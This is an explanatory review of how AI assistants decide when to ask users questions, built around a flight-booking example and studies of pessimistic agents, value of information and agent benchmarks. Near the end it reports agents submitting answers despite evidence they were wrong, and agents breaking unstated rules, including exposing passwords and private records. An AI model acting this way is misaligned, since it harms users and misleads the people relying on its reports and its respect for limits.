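Suppose a traveller tells her assistant, "Always take the cheapest flight." At the time, every connection on her usual routes was a short walk, so the instruction suited her whether or not she minds a bus between terminals, and it gives the agent no evidence about buses. Years later, the cheapest flight includes a bus. The agent thinks there is a 0.8 probability that she doesn't mind it, which would make the flight worth 10, and a 0.2 probability that she can't manage it, which would make the flight worth 0. A flight without a bus is worth 7 either way. The cheapest flight has the higher expected utility, at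 8, but a *risk-averse planner* compares the worst cases, 0 and 7, and chooses the flight without a bus.

In the paper's example, a designer gives a robot rewards for crossing grass and dirt but forgets that lava exists. When the robot first meets lava, it can't tell whether the designer would have approved of crossing it, so it goes around. Minimax regret has a similar purpose, but the robot's planner compares utilities instead of regrets.

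This caution needs a limit, because if the agent considers enough accounts of the user, every flight will be terrible under one of them. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2020) designed an agent that considers only the more probable models of the world and chooses the plan whose worst outcome under those models is least bad. A setting controls how many models it includes, and therefore how pessimistic it is. Because a pessimistic agent avoids trying anything new, it can hand a decision to a mentor and learn from what the mentor does. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it defers falls to zero. With enough pessimism, it is also very unlikely ever to cause a kind of event that has never happened before.

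The proof assumes that one of the agent's models is true, so it doesn't cover an assistant with no concept of mobility. The calculations are also impractical except in simple environments.

### How often the agent must ask for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, looked for a guarantee that doesn't need Bayesian inference. At each of T steps, the agent meets a situation x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what she would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding a catastrophe, meaning any harm that can't be repaired. The agent never observes this probability. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the probabilities at each step, so a low probability at any one step makes the overall chance low.

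They want two things as T grows. The agent's total chance of avoiding catastrophe should approach the mentor's, and the share of steps at which it asks should approach zero. They assume *local generalization*, which means that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between situations x and x′, and L is a constant (not the expected loss from the off-switch game).

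This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks at a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, even when the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, with the safe action in each one independent of the rest. To see how it works, take a million steps, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 1,000 questions:

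1. The questions cover at most a tenth of the sections. In the others, the agent has to guess between two actions and is wrong half the time.
2. The sections are so narrow that local generalization keeps each wrong guess fairly safe. The average risk is 1 in 40,000.
3. The agent makes at least 450,000 wrong guesses, so it can expect about 11 catastrophes' worth of risk. Its chance of avoiding them all is less than 1 in 50,000.

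Asking rarely becomes safe if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn. The agent must know a class of rules that includes the mentor's, and one of two further conditions must hold:

- The class has a finite *VC dimension*, and the situations are *smooth*. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the rules in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. Smoothness means that nobody can aim precisely at the agent's weak points, because no group of situations is more than a fixed number of times likelier than it would be if all were equally likely.
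- The class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure of complexity. In that case, an opponent may choose each situation after seeing everything the agent has done.

Suppose a traveller accepts connections longer than some fixed time and refuses the rest. The set of such rules has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, because an opponent can always pick a time between the longest connection she has refused and the shortest she has accepted. Airline timetables aren't chosen to exploit gaps in an assistant's knowledge, so the smooth condition is more natural for flights. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a finite VC dimension is enough in general when an opponent chooses the situations.

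The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate rule. At random moments it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of rules that disagreed with her. Otherwise it randomly picks a rule, favoring those with higher weights, and checks whether the mentor has taken the rule's recommended action in a similar situation. If she has, the agent acts, and if not, it asks her. The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and the similarity check keeps each mistake from being very dangerous.

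The guarantee describes the long run, and it weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If n numbers describe a situation, the upper limit on the number of questions over T steps grows roughly as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit over a million steps is 100,000 questions when n is 1 and about 720,000 when n is 10, though an agent may need fewer. The agent also has to measure similarity by the things that matter. If its description of a connection leaves out the bus between terminals, two connections can look identical even though the traveller can manage only one of them.

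The agent is also only as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid high-stakes applications when no available mentor is almost always safe. A flight assistant's mentor is usually the traveller herself, who can overlook the word "non-refundable".

An assistant has to do more than avoid catastrophe, which it could do by never buying a ticket. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn nearly as much reward as possible when some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the world. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that does this under standard learning assumptions. Its shortfall in reward and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the average of each per step approaches zero. Someone who flies ten times a year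 won't take enough flights in her lifetime for those averages to settle. Her assistant would have to learn mostly from other travellers when to be cautious, and save its questions for the ways in which she differs from them.

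## Choosing what to learn about the user

An agent that decides to learn before it acts has to choose what to learn. With a specific goal, such as "find out by Thursday whether the traveller can change planes in 35 minutes", it knows whom to ask and when it can stop, whereas "learn more about the traveller" is too vague to be much help. An explicit goal to learn something is called a *knowledge goal*, a term from the research that Ram and Leake collected in *Goal-Driven Learning* in the 1990s. The book's central idea is that a learner should decide what information it needs by considering its tasks, what it already knows, and its opportunities to learn.

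In the preface, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell describes a chess player who has just lost her queen. A program that only looks for patterns would need hundreds or thousands of such losses to find what the positions have in common. A person can learn from a handful because she looks for the cause. She notices the knight that threatened her king and queen at once, and ignores the three pawns in the second row. Likewise, when a user cancels a booking, an assistant should look for a reason before waiting for more cancellations.

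In Cox and Ram's (1999) theory, a reasoner works out what caused its failure, sets a learning goal, and chooses a learning method that suits the goal.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

A method that repairs one fault in a user model can be useless for another.

| Fault | Knowledge goal | Method that suits | Method that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain belief (accuracy) | Does price or time matter more on this trip? | A direct question, or more of her choices | Asking whether anything is unusual about the trip |
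| Missing desire (completeness) | Does she want something the agent hasn't considered? | An open question, or examples that teach a new feature | Asking again about price and time |
| Old belief (currency) | Which airport is nearest to her now? | Asking her to confirm or correct the old belief | Rereading the notes that produced it |

The wheelchair user's assistant needs to ask her an open question, or use a method like the feature traces that people used to teach a robot arm. But an open question works poorly for choosing between two known possibilities, because she may answer without mentioning either. To check an old belief, the agent can tell her what it has recorded and when it learned this. Asking "Which airport is nearest to you now?" is probably safer than asking "The northern airport as usual?", because she may say yes to the second question out of habit.

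The agent also benefits from considering why it lacks a fact. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists five reasons why an organization's records omit something its staff know: nobody ever wrote it down, an accident has just happened, new information has arrived, a rule has changed, or somebody made an error in the record. An assistant could meet all five with one traveller. She has always needed extra time to change planes, she sprained her ankle yesterday, her meeting has moved, her employer has a new travel policy, or her file contains the wrong passport number. A question about her usual needs might uncover the first but not the others, so the agent should also ask what is different this time.

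### Three rules for picking a question

Once the agent has several possible questions, it needs a way to rank them. Much of the research uses *information gain*, the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs:

IG(q) = H(b) − Σ P(y | q) · H(b_y)

An agent can instead rank questions by the value of information, which measures only how much the answers would improve its decision. The two rules can rank questions differently even when every question is about the same desire.

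Suppose the agent wants to know the most a traveller would pay to avoid a stop. It assigns probability 0.3 to each of €0, €50 and €100, and 0.1 to €300. Today a direct flight costs €200 more than one with a stop. The agent can ask whether she would pay €25, €75 or €200 to avoid the stop, and she will answer correctly.

| Would she pay this much? | Information gain | Value for today's booking | Expected agreement about next year's trips |
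|---|---|---|---|
| €25 | 0.88 bits | €0 | 97% |
| €75 | 0.97 bits | €0 | 73% |
| €200 | 0.47 bits | €10 | 68% |

An agent that maximizes information gain asks about €75, because that question splits its beliefs most evenly. But the answer can't change today's booking. Without asking, the agent expects her to value a direct flight at €75 on average, so it buys the flight with the stop. If she says yes, the average rises to €150, which is still less than the direct flight's extra price of €200. The agent should ask about €200 instead. There is only a one in ten chance that she says yes, but the agent would then buy a direct flight worth €100 more to her than its extra price, so the question is worth €10 on average.

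The last column represents a third rule, which Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. They point out that many different accounts of a person lead to the same behaviour, and that an agent wastes questions if it tries to tell those accounts apart. Their rule picks the question after which the remaining accounts should agree most about what to do:

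score(q) = Σ P(y | q) · E[f(θ, θ′)]

Here θ and θ′ are two accounts drawn independently from the agent's beliefs after the answer y, and f measures how well they agree. The designer chooses f, which in the example is the share of next year's ten trips on which both accounts would lead to the same booking. A direct flight costs €25 more on eight of these trips and €200 more on the other two. Two accounts drawn before any question would agree on 63% of the trips. Asking about €25 raises this to 97%, because the answer settles which flight to book on the eight common trips. Asking about €75 raises it less, because the answer "no" leaves both €0 and €50 possible, which would lead to different bookings on those eight trips.

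If the agent counted all ten trips, the value of information would also favour the €25 question, which would be worth €60, compared with €20 for the €200 question and nothing for the €75 one. To calculate the value of information, though, the agent must know how much each mistake would cost and what the best action would be under each set of beliefs. Ellis and colleagues' rule needs only a measure of agreement, but if f counts every disagreement equally, the rule treats a €5 mistake like a €500 one.

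The rule was tested in three settings where the agent learned in one kind of situation and acted in another, as a flight assistant does when it learns from short domestic trips and then has to book a long one. In the first, the agent learned about artificial options with 15 features, ten of which were distributed differently in the second situation. In the second, it learned where to hold a patient's spoon using one model of robot arm and then applied this to a different arm. In the third, it learned a person's idea of good writing from comments on a veterinary forum and applied it to a philosophy forum. The new rule beat information gain in all three, by up to 85% on the measure used. However, a program simulated every answer, and about 95% of the answers matched the simulated person's preferences.

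Information gain still has advantages. An agent can calculate it without specifying a decision, so it suits an agent that has just met a user and can't predict what she will ask for. It also tends to avoid questions that the user would find hard. It equals the agent's uncertainty about her answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew exactly what she wanted. A choice between two flights she likes equally scores near zero, because her answer would be random even if the agent knew her preferences. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), simulated users gave fewer wrong answers to questions chosen this way than to those chosen by an older rule, which tried to rule out as much of the hypothesis space as possible. Researchers still use information gain with much larger models of what people want, as in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient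 Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026).

### Asking, watching and other sources

Asking is only one way to reach a knowledge goal. Each source has its own price and goes wrong in its own way.

| Source | Price | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question | An interruption, and some thought | She describes her usual trips, or the wording sways her |
| Offering a choice of flights | Time to compare them | She picks almost at random between similar flights |
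| Watching what she books | Slow learning | She booked the only flight available, or made a slip |
| Trying something reversible | A fee, or a booking to undo | She puts up with a mistake, and the agent counts it as a success |
| Reading her records | Some of her privacy | The record is old, incomplete or about someone else |

Asking the user to choose between two well-chosen flights can be more useful than asking her about price and time in general. Ellis and colleagues describe a method by Nils Wilde and others that finds two probable accounts of the user that would be most harmful to confuse, then shows her the best option under each. For the flight home, these would be the cheap flight and the fast one. Working out the best plan under every account may be hard for a robot, but a flight assistant only has to sort a list of flights.

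An agent finds it harder to learn by watching its user once it takes over the task. In *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, Perrault and Boutilier (2019) give the example of electricity that becomes cheaper at night. The householder was always asleep then, so her past behaviour doesn't show how she would have responded to the lower price. Similarly, an assistant that books all of a traveller's flights has no independent choices to learn from.

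The sources also work well together. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* describes how to learn from demonstrations and then refine the result by offering choices. A flight assistant could form its first beliefs from a year of bookings, then ask about whatever the bookings don't show.

### Asking at the right moment

People often find it easier to judge a situation they are in than one they imagine. Perrault and Boutilier cite figures showing that home buyers visit ten homes on average and that 80% of buyers know whether a home is right for them as soon as they step inside. In their model, the burden of a question and the noise in the answer both depend on what the user is experiencing or has recently experienced.

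Their main example is a system that controls a home's heating and cooling. It asks how much a householder would have to save on electricity to accept a temperature one degree higher for an hour. If x₀ and x₁ are the two situations she has to compare, the typical size of the error in her answer is:

σ = c₁ + c₂ · [ d(x₀, x₁) + min over i of (1 + δ)^(t−i) · ( d(x₀, xᵢ) + d(x₁, xᵢ) ) ]

Here d is the distance between two situations, xᵢ is the situation she was in at hour i, t is the present hour, and δ is how fast an experience fades. The constant c₁ keeps the error above zero, and c₂ sets how much distance matters. In the experiments, both constants were 0.05 and δ was 1% an hour. If the two situations are one unit apart and she is in one of them now, the error is 0.05 + 0.05 × 2, or 0.15. If she was last in that situation 100 hours ago, and no later experience is a better guide, the error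 grows to about 0.24. The burden of the question grows similarly, with an extra amount for situations that are almost too similar to tell apart.

A simulation modelled householders over 1,000 hours, using real weather and electricity prices from Austin, Texas. The system could ask one question every hour. An agent that asked only when the value of information exceeded the burden of asking asked about 180 questions, for a total burden of $58. An agent that asked every hour imposed a burden of $348. Net of these burdens, the selective agent earned the householder $892 and the other earned $664. A system that never changed the temperature earned $514, and one that knew the householder's preferences from the start earned $1,248.

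A second test ran through 500 hours of winter, 500 hours of summer, and then the same winter hours again. The selective agent asked more questions when summer began, because it knew little about what the householder liked in hot weather. It didn't do so when winter returned, because it had kept what it learned earlier. Agents that had used up a fixed number of questions did badly in summer.

The researchers built the simulated householders to find recent situations easier to judge, so the results show how an agent could exploit this tendency but not how strong it is in people. They also assumed that recent experience makes answers less noisy without biasing them. A traveller who has just run for a connecting flight can describe well how it felt, but she may exaggerate how much she would pay to avoid doing it again. Her assistant could ask her when she lands and again a week later.

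An agent might arrange an experience so that it can ask the user about it. Perrault and Boutilier prove that an agent can sometimes gain a great deal by first moving to a situation where it can ask a useful question. For example, an agent that books travel might give someone a tight connection to find out whether she can tolerate it. The agent should tell her that it is an experiment and let her refuse.

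### Learning the value of questions from logs

The rules so far all need explicit beliefs about the user. A company with many customers can avoid this. In *Model-Free Preference Elicitation*, Martin, Boutilier and colleagues train a neural network on logs of earlier conversations to make two predictions from the questions and answers so far, h:

- P(r | h, q), the probability that the user gives the response r to the question q.
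- EU(h), how much she would like the recommendation that the system would make now.

The value of a question is then the expected rise in the second prediction.

Suppose the network predicts that a traveller would rate the system's current suggestion at 6 out of 10. It also predicts a 30% chance that she would answer yes to "Do you need to arrive before the evening?" If she says yes, the system could make a suggestion worth 9. If she says no, its suggestion would still be worth 6. Asking the question is therefore worth 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 6 − 6 = 0.9 points. The system can calculate this without working out a probability for any account of what she wants.

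They tested this with data on films and music, asking questions such as whether the user liked science fiction. The method led to recommendations as good as or better than those of a system with an explicit user model, and usually took much less time. Looking several questions ahead could improve the recommendations further, but an exhaustive search was practical only on the smallest of the three datasets.

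Synthetic users gave all the answers. The training conversations included randomly chosen questions, while a company's real logs would cover fewer possibilities because its system would keep asking the same few questions. Someone must also measure each user's satisfaction, either with a survey or with a proxy such as how long she used the product. A larger drawback for a flight assistant is that the network has no list of beliefs that anyone can inspect. If few customers in the logs used wheelchairs, the network may never suggest a question about mobility, and the agent has no separate record of the user to check for what is missing.

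### How language models choose their questions

Language models can write new questions, whereas older methods had to pick them from a list. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin, Noah Goodman and Jacob Andreas introduced *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE. The model interviews a person in free-form language, asking open questions or inventing difficult cases, and uses the conversation to predict what the person would want. They tested it on recommending content, checking email addresses and moral questions. The answers were often more informative than instructions that people wrote themselves, and the interviews raised considerations people hadn't thought of. But prompting a model to ask informative questions doesn't ensure that the answers will affect its decision.

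Tang and colleagues built a benchmark, Ask2Decide, to measure whether they do. It has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling minibuses or assigning nurses. An operator knows facts that the agent's records lack, and the agent can question the operator before it submits a plan. A solver, which is a program that finds the best plan mathematically, works out how much harm can come from not knowing each fact h:

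Δ_h = min over x of max { loss of x if h is false, loss of x if h is true }

A plan x has a loss of 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out. If one plan is best whether or not h is true, Δ_h is zero and the agent has no reason to ask about h. This is minimax regret again, applied to a single fact.

In one task, two minibuses collect passengers. The first has to be back by 10:00, not 11:40 as recorded, and this changes the best plan. The second has to be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't change the best plan. Tang and colleagues call a fact like the second deadline a *twin*. An agent that asks about everything will learn both deadlines, while one that thinks about its plan should mostly ask about the first.

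A fact can also affect the result without affecting the decision. In a task about blending sweets, a change in the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same once the agent knows the other facts. Similarly, a new tax on every flight to Lisbon would make a traveller's trip more expensive, but knowing about it wouldn't help her assistant choose between the flights.

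The table gives the average loss of each model's first plan when the model knew all the facts from the start and when it had to ask. The last two columns give the share of relevant facts and of twins that the model learned before submitting that plan.

| Model | Questions per task | Loss, told everything | Loss, had to ask | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 52% | 41% |
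| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 3% | 0% |

The models could usually solve a fully described problem, but they learned relevant facts only slightly more often than twins. Asking more questions didn't help much on large problems. In one group of 17 such tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

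We should be careful about applying these results to desires, because only 9% of the hidden facts changed what the plan should aim for. The rest concerned circumstances, such as a closed road or a broken truck. The rules also prevented the operator from answering general questions like "any other constraints?", since one such question could have revealed everything. With a real traveller, a general question is often the best way to discover a missing desire. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

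In the benchmark's study with people, nineteen participants played the operator in 79 sessions. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. Rejections still helped GLM-5.3 Flash, even though it had asked almost nothing. With up to two revisions, its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62. A flight assistant can therefore learn from showing a draft itinerary, but it should expect users to say only "no, that won't work," and ask a follow-up question when they do.

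Tang and colleagues suggest that the solver could rank possible questions for the agent. This seems safer than relying on the model's judgement of what is worth knowing, because that judgement varies widely between models. In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, De Lima and Yang (2026) compared the judgements of 11 open-weight models. They asked each model whether each of 142 short arguments provided information worth pursuing for each of 71 topics, and used the probability it assigned to "Yes" as the score.

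Most correlations between pairs of models were between 0.20 and 0.60, and one small model, Phi-4-mini, never exceeded 0.22 with any other. All the models considered an argument about the difficulty of passing laws with many political parties worth pursuing for a debate about multi-party systems. For a debate about collectivism, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the same argument a score of 1.00, while the three Qwen models gave it scores at or near zero. So two assistants with identical instructions could look for quite different facts about the same traveller if they run on different models. The study compared the models only with each other, not with correct answers, so it can't show which chose well.

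De Lima and Yang also identify a case that the value of information doesn't cover. A recruiter may want to learn about a candidate before knowing what decision the facts will serve. Whether the candidate would relocate and whether they prefer coffee to tea can each provide one bit of information, but the first is worth far more. An assistant meeting a new traveller is in a similar position. It could imagine a range of trips she might take and ask questions that would help with many of them, as in the example with next year's flights.

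### Reusing what stays the same

An agent can ask fewer questions if it separates what a user wants today from the more lasting desires behind it. *From Strangers to Assistants* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated household robot called FAMER. GPT-4o played the resident, who had five characteristics, such as a sweet tooth or a liking for alcohol, each at one of three levels. In one task, the resident wanted two or four of ten possible snacks and gave only hints, such as "something sweet and crunchy". The resident's characteristics stayed the same over three episodes, but the snacks they wanted could change.

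FAMER first reviews which snacks the resident has confirmed, what it has inferred about the resident's characteristics, and what is still uncertain. It then asks about a specific gap. It also remembers where things are, such as juice in the fridge. FAMER achieved the maximum score in nearly every episode, with much less conversation than the one rival system that could ask questions. The other two rivals had to find out what the resident wanted by trial and error. Performance fell substantially when the researchers removed either the reasoning about desires or the review before asking.

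The researchers' instructions made the simulated resident less willing to talk in later episodes, and the measure of conversation included the resident's own words. A drop in conversation across episodes may therefore be partly due to the resident's shorter replies. The fixed characteristics also included hunger and thirst, which in a real home would change from hour to hour. A flight assistant would have to decide which beliefs about a traveller to keep for her next trip. She will probably still need extra time between flights, but she may no longer have the same reason to save money.

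### When the question shapes the answer

All these methods assume that the user already has a preference the agent can discover. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often work out what they prefer only when asked, and that the way of asking affects the result. In a well-known example from his earlier experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein, many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second. If their preference had been settled, choosing and pricing should have favoured the same bet.

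A traveller might say no to "Would you pay €60 more to avoid a stop?" and also no to "Would you accept a stop to save €60?" The two questions describe the same pair of tickets. An agent that asked only the first would conclude that she prefers the cheaper ticket with a stop, and one that asked only the second would conclude the opposite. Treating her answer as noisy doesn't fully solve this, because the same wording would bias her answer in the same direction each time.

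The agent can test for the problem by asking again in a different way on another occasion, or by comparing her answer with what she books. It can rely on the results if they agree. Otherwise, she may not have made up her mind, and a more confident estimate would be a mistake. The agent could then show her both flights with their prices and journey times, or give her a chance to try one. Perrault and Boutilier's approach also helps, since she needs to imagine less when she has just experienced what she is being asked about.

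Stuart Armstrong raises a related difficulty in *Learning (meta-)preferences*. People have *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about how they form and act on their preferences. For example, someone may procrastinate and wish she didn't. Armstrong considers an agent that infers what people want from their behaviour, then removes from that estimate the influences they would themselves reject. The agent might ask people which influences they would reject, but its choice of questions could influence what they endorse.

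One of his examples shows how easily this could happen. Most people would agree that an option they don't take shouldn't affect their choice among the others. But a polite dinner guest may take the second-largest piece of cake to avoid seeming greedy. If the largest piece weren't there, she would take a smaller one, and see nothing wrong with that. An agent that asked her only about the general principle would treat her choice of cake as an error. If it asked about the cake first, she might never endorse the principle.

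Armstrong suggests that the agent could learn from data it can't influence, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. It would then estimate what she wanted before they met. This prevents it from steering her, but the estimate gets older every month, and the agent can't use her answers to correct it. He also recommends staying close to the meta-preferences people hold most strongly. A flight assistant could follow both suggestions by comparing her answers with bookings she made before using it, and asking her about any large difference.

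### The price of being known

Questions take up the user's attention, and an agent that asks too many can leave her worse off than one that does nothing. In Perrault and Boutilier's 1,000-hour test, the simulated householders valued each hour 1% less than the one before. By this measure, the system that never changed the temperature earned $57.30 on average, an agent that asked 200 questions at the start earned $55.00, and one that asked every hour earned $48.00. The selective agent earned $64.60 because it spread its questions out and skipped many of them.

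Even an easy question burdens the traveller by interrupting her. An assistant can reduce this burden by asking when she is already dealing with a trip, or by putting two related questions in one message. It should also notice when she stops answering. Martin and colleagues treat quitting as one response to a question, so their method could in principle learn which questions make people quit. But in their tests, synthetic users quit with the same probability at every step, whatever the question.

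An agent can read the user's email and calendar instead of asking her questions, which saves her attention but reduces her privacy. Martin and colleagues note that privacy constraints may limit the use of past interactions, and that asking gives users more control because they can state their preferences directly. Neither asking nor reading is always better. A traveller may be happy for her assistant to get her meeting time from her calendar, but not want it to infer a pregnancy from her appointments.

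A precise knowledge goal limits how much the agent has to find out. To choose a connecting flight, it needs to know how long the user takes to change planes, and it can ask that without asking about her health. Ranking questions by the value of information limits collection further, because the agent then has no reason to collect a fact that couldn't change its decisions. If it maximized information gain instead, it would have a reason to collect any fact it was unsure of. This limit weakens when the agent plans for years of future trips, because almost any fact might be useful eventually. The agent can include the loss of privacy in the burden c(q), but only the user can judge how large that loss is, so it should ask her once which sources it may read and let her change her answer later.

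## How well current language-model agents judge when they know enough

Most assistants built on language models don't calculate the value of asking a question. Dong and colleagues had to add this calculation to their assistant. Without it, a model decides whether to ask as it works, much as it decides which file to open next. Researchers test this judgement by hiding information the agent needs and checking whether it notices that the information is missing.

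The hidden facts in these tests are usually things like a threshold, a file name or a rule, and rarely matters of personal taste. But the agent still has to recognize that it doesn't know what someone wants well enough to take the next step, just as an assistant does when a traveller has left a wish unstated.

### Gaps that appear during the work

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, took 150 programming tasks and 150 database questions that leading models could mostly solve, and had experts put three to five gaps in each. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing values, 36% are requests with several possible readings, and 22% are contradictions. One question about a racing database, for instance, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The experts rejected gaps that an agent could fill with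 a common default, and kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking.

The agent could ask questions of a simulated colleague, played by another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, which had a list of the gaps and their answers. If a question targeted one of the gaps, the colleague supplied the missing information. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant question". According to Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, every agent was told in its instructions that it could ask a knowledgeable person about anything it couldn't work out for itself.

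The researchers score the questions with *Ask-F1*, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that it resolves:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a request has five gaps and the agent asks four questions, three of which resolve a gap each. Its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.6, so its Ask-F1 is 0.67. If it asks 50 questions and resolves four gaps, its recall rises to 0.8 but its precision falls to 0.08, and its Ask-F1 is about 0.15. An agent that asks one good question and guesses the rest scores 0.33. The formula gives every gap the same weight, which is reasonable here because any gap left unresolved is enough to ruin the task. Equal weights would suit a flight assistant less well, since a gap about the seat would count as much as one about the date.

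Trinh and colleagues published the test in April 2026 with results for four models. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| | Databases, told everything | Databases, had to ask | Programming, told everything | Programming, had to ask | Ask-F1, databases / programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 22 / 33 |
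| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 32 / 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 45 / 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 58 / 30 |

Over both kinds of task, the paper puts success at 75% to 89% with complete information and 4% to 24% when the model had to judge when to ask. (The averages of the figures above run from 77% to 87% with complete information.)

The fall makes the agents' judgement look worse than it is, because an agent fails if it misses a single gap. On the database questions, Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps. If it had the same chance with each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to the 39% it scored. Missing one gap can still matter to the user. A flight assistant that notices most of what it doesn't know can book a bad trip if it misses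 the user's need for a wheelchair.

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked between one and two questions per task, although the tasks had nearly four gaps on average. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only about a third of them were relevant. Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized a problem but didn't act on it. A language model classified 20 of its database failures in which it had pursued the wrong objective or made something up, and found eight in which Opus submitted its answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong, even though it could have asked. In the terms that Nelson and Narens used for memory, its monitoring worked but its control failed. The same was true of the memory systems in the STALE test that found a newer remark and then ignored it.

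Newer models score far higher. The best score on the leaderboard in June 2026 was 28%, by Claude Opus 4.7. In October Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80%, Muse Spark 1.3 at 67% and GPT-6 Astra at 65%, apparently on the same measure. So the range of 4% to 24% describes the models of last spring. The October list gives one score per model and doesn't show how many questions each model needed. Two thirds of the tasks are public, along with a recipe for training on them, so some of the improvement may be specific to this kind of test.

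### Gaps that stop the work and gaps that don't

Every gap in HiL-Bench eventually leads to failure. In *AM-BENCH* (October 2026), Huang, Li and colleagues compared gaps that differ in whether they lead to failure. They adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a shared folder or writing a report from an access log. They wrote each task once in full and then in six versions where the goal, the context or the constraints were either unclear or missing. The context is what the agent needs to know to do the work, such as which data source to trust. The constraints are rules about what it may do or look at.

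The researchers tested five models (two versions of DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3), each in four *harnesses*. A harness is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, carrying out its actions and deciding what it sees. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. Programs checked whether the agent had finished the task and whether it had kept to the constraints in the full version. When an agent asked for information or permission, nobody replied. Another language model, GPT-5.5, identified the runs in which this happened, and the researchers audited its labels.

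| What the request lacked | Finished the task | Kept the constraints | Did both | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| A clear goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Any goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Clear context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Key context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Clear constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Any mention of the constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

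When the instructions left out the constraints, the agents finished as many tasks as they did with full instructions, but broke a rule in every task they finished. They also asked least often in this case. This is the problem of completeness again, and it is especially hard to notice here because a missing constraint doesn't stop the agent, whereas a missing goal soon does and so gives it a reason to ask. For example, a flight assistant can't book anything until it knows where its user is going, but it can buy her a ticket without knowing that her employer has banned the airline.

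The zero in the last row should be read with care, because the programs checked the agents against rules that nobody had told them, and an agent can hardly obey a rule it has no way of knowing. Agents could have suspected some of the rules more easily than others, such as the ones that protected passwords and private records. In one combination of model and harness, 95% of the runs with missing constraints exposed such data. An agent could learn to ask before it opens anything private, even when nothing in the request suggests a rule.

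The low completion rates for missing goals also mix good behaviour with bad, because an agent that stopped to ask counted as not finishing. In the same combination, 112 of 141 runs without a goal ended unfinished but within the rules. The agent asked for information in 55 of these and simply failed to finish in the other 57.

Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers to the agents' questions would have helped by replacing the result of each run that included a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the full instructions. This raised the share of runs that did everything right from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing. Most of the agents that broke an unstated rule had never asked anything, so answers couldn't have helped them. The estimates are generous because the researchers assumed that a reply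 would supply everything missing and disregarded any rule the agent had broken before it asked.

### How much damage a mistake could do

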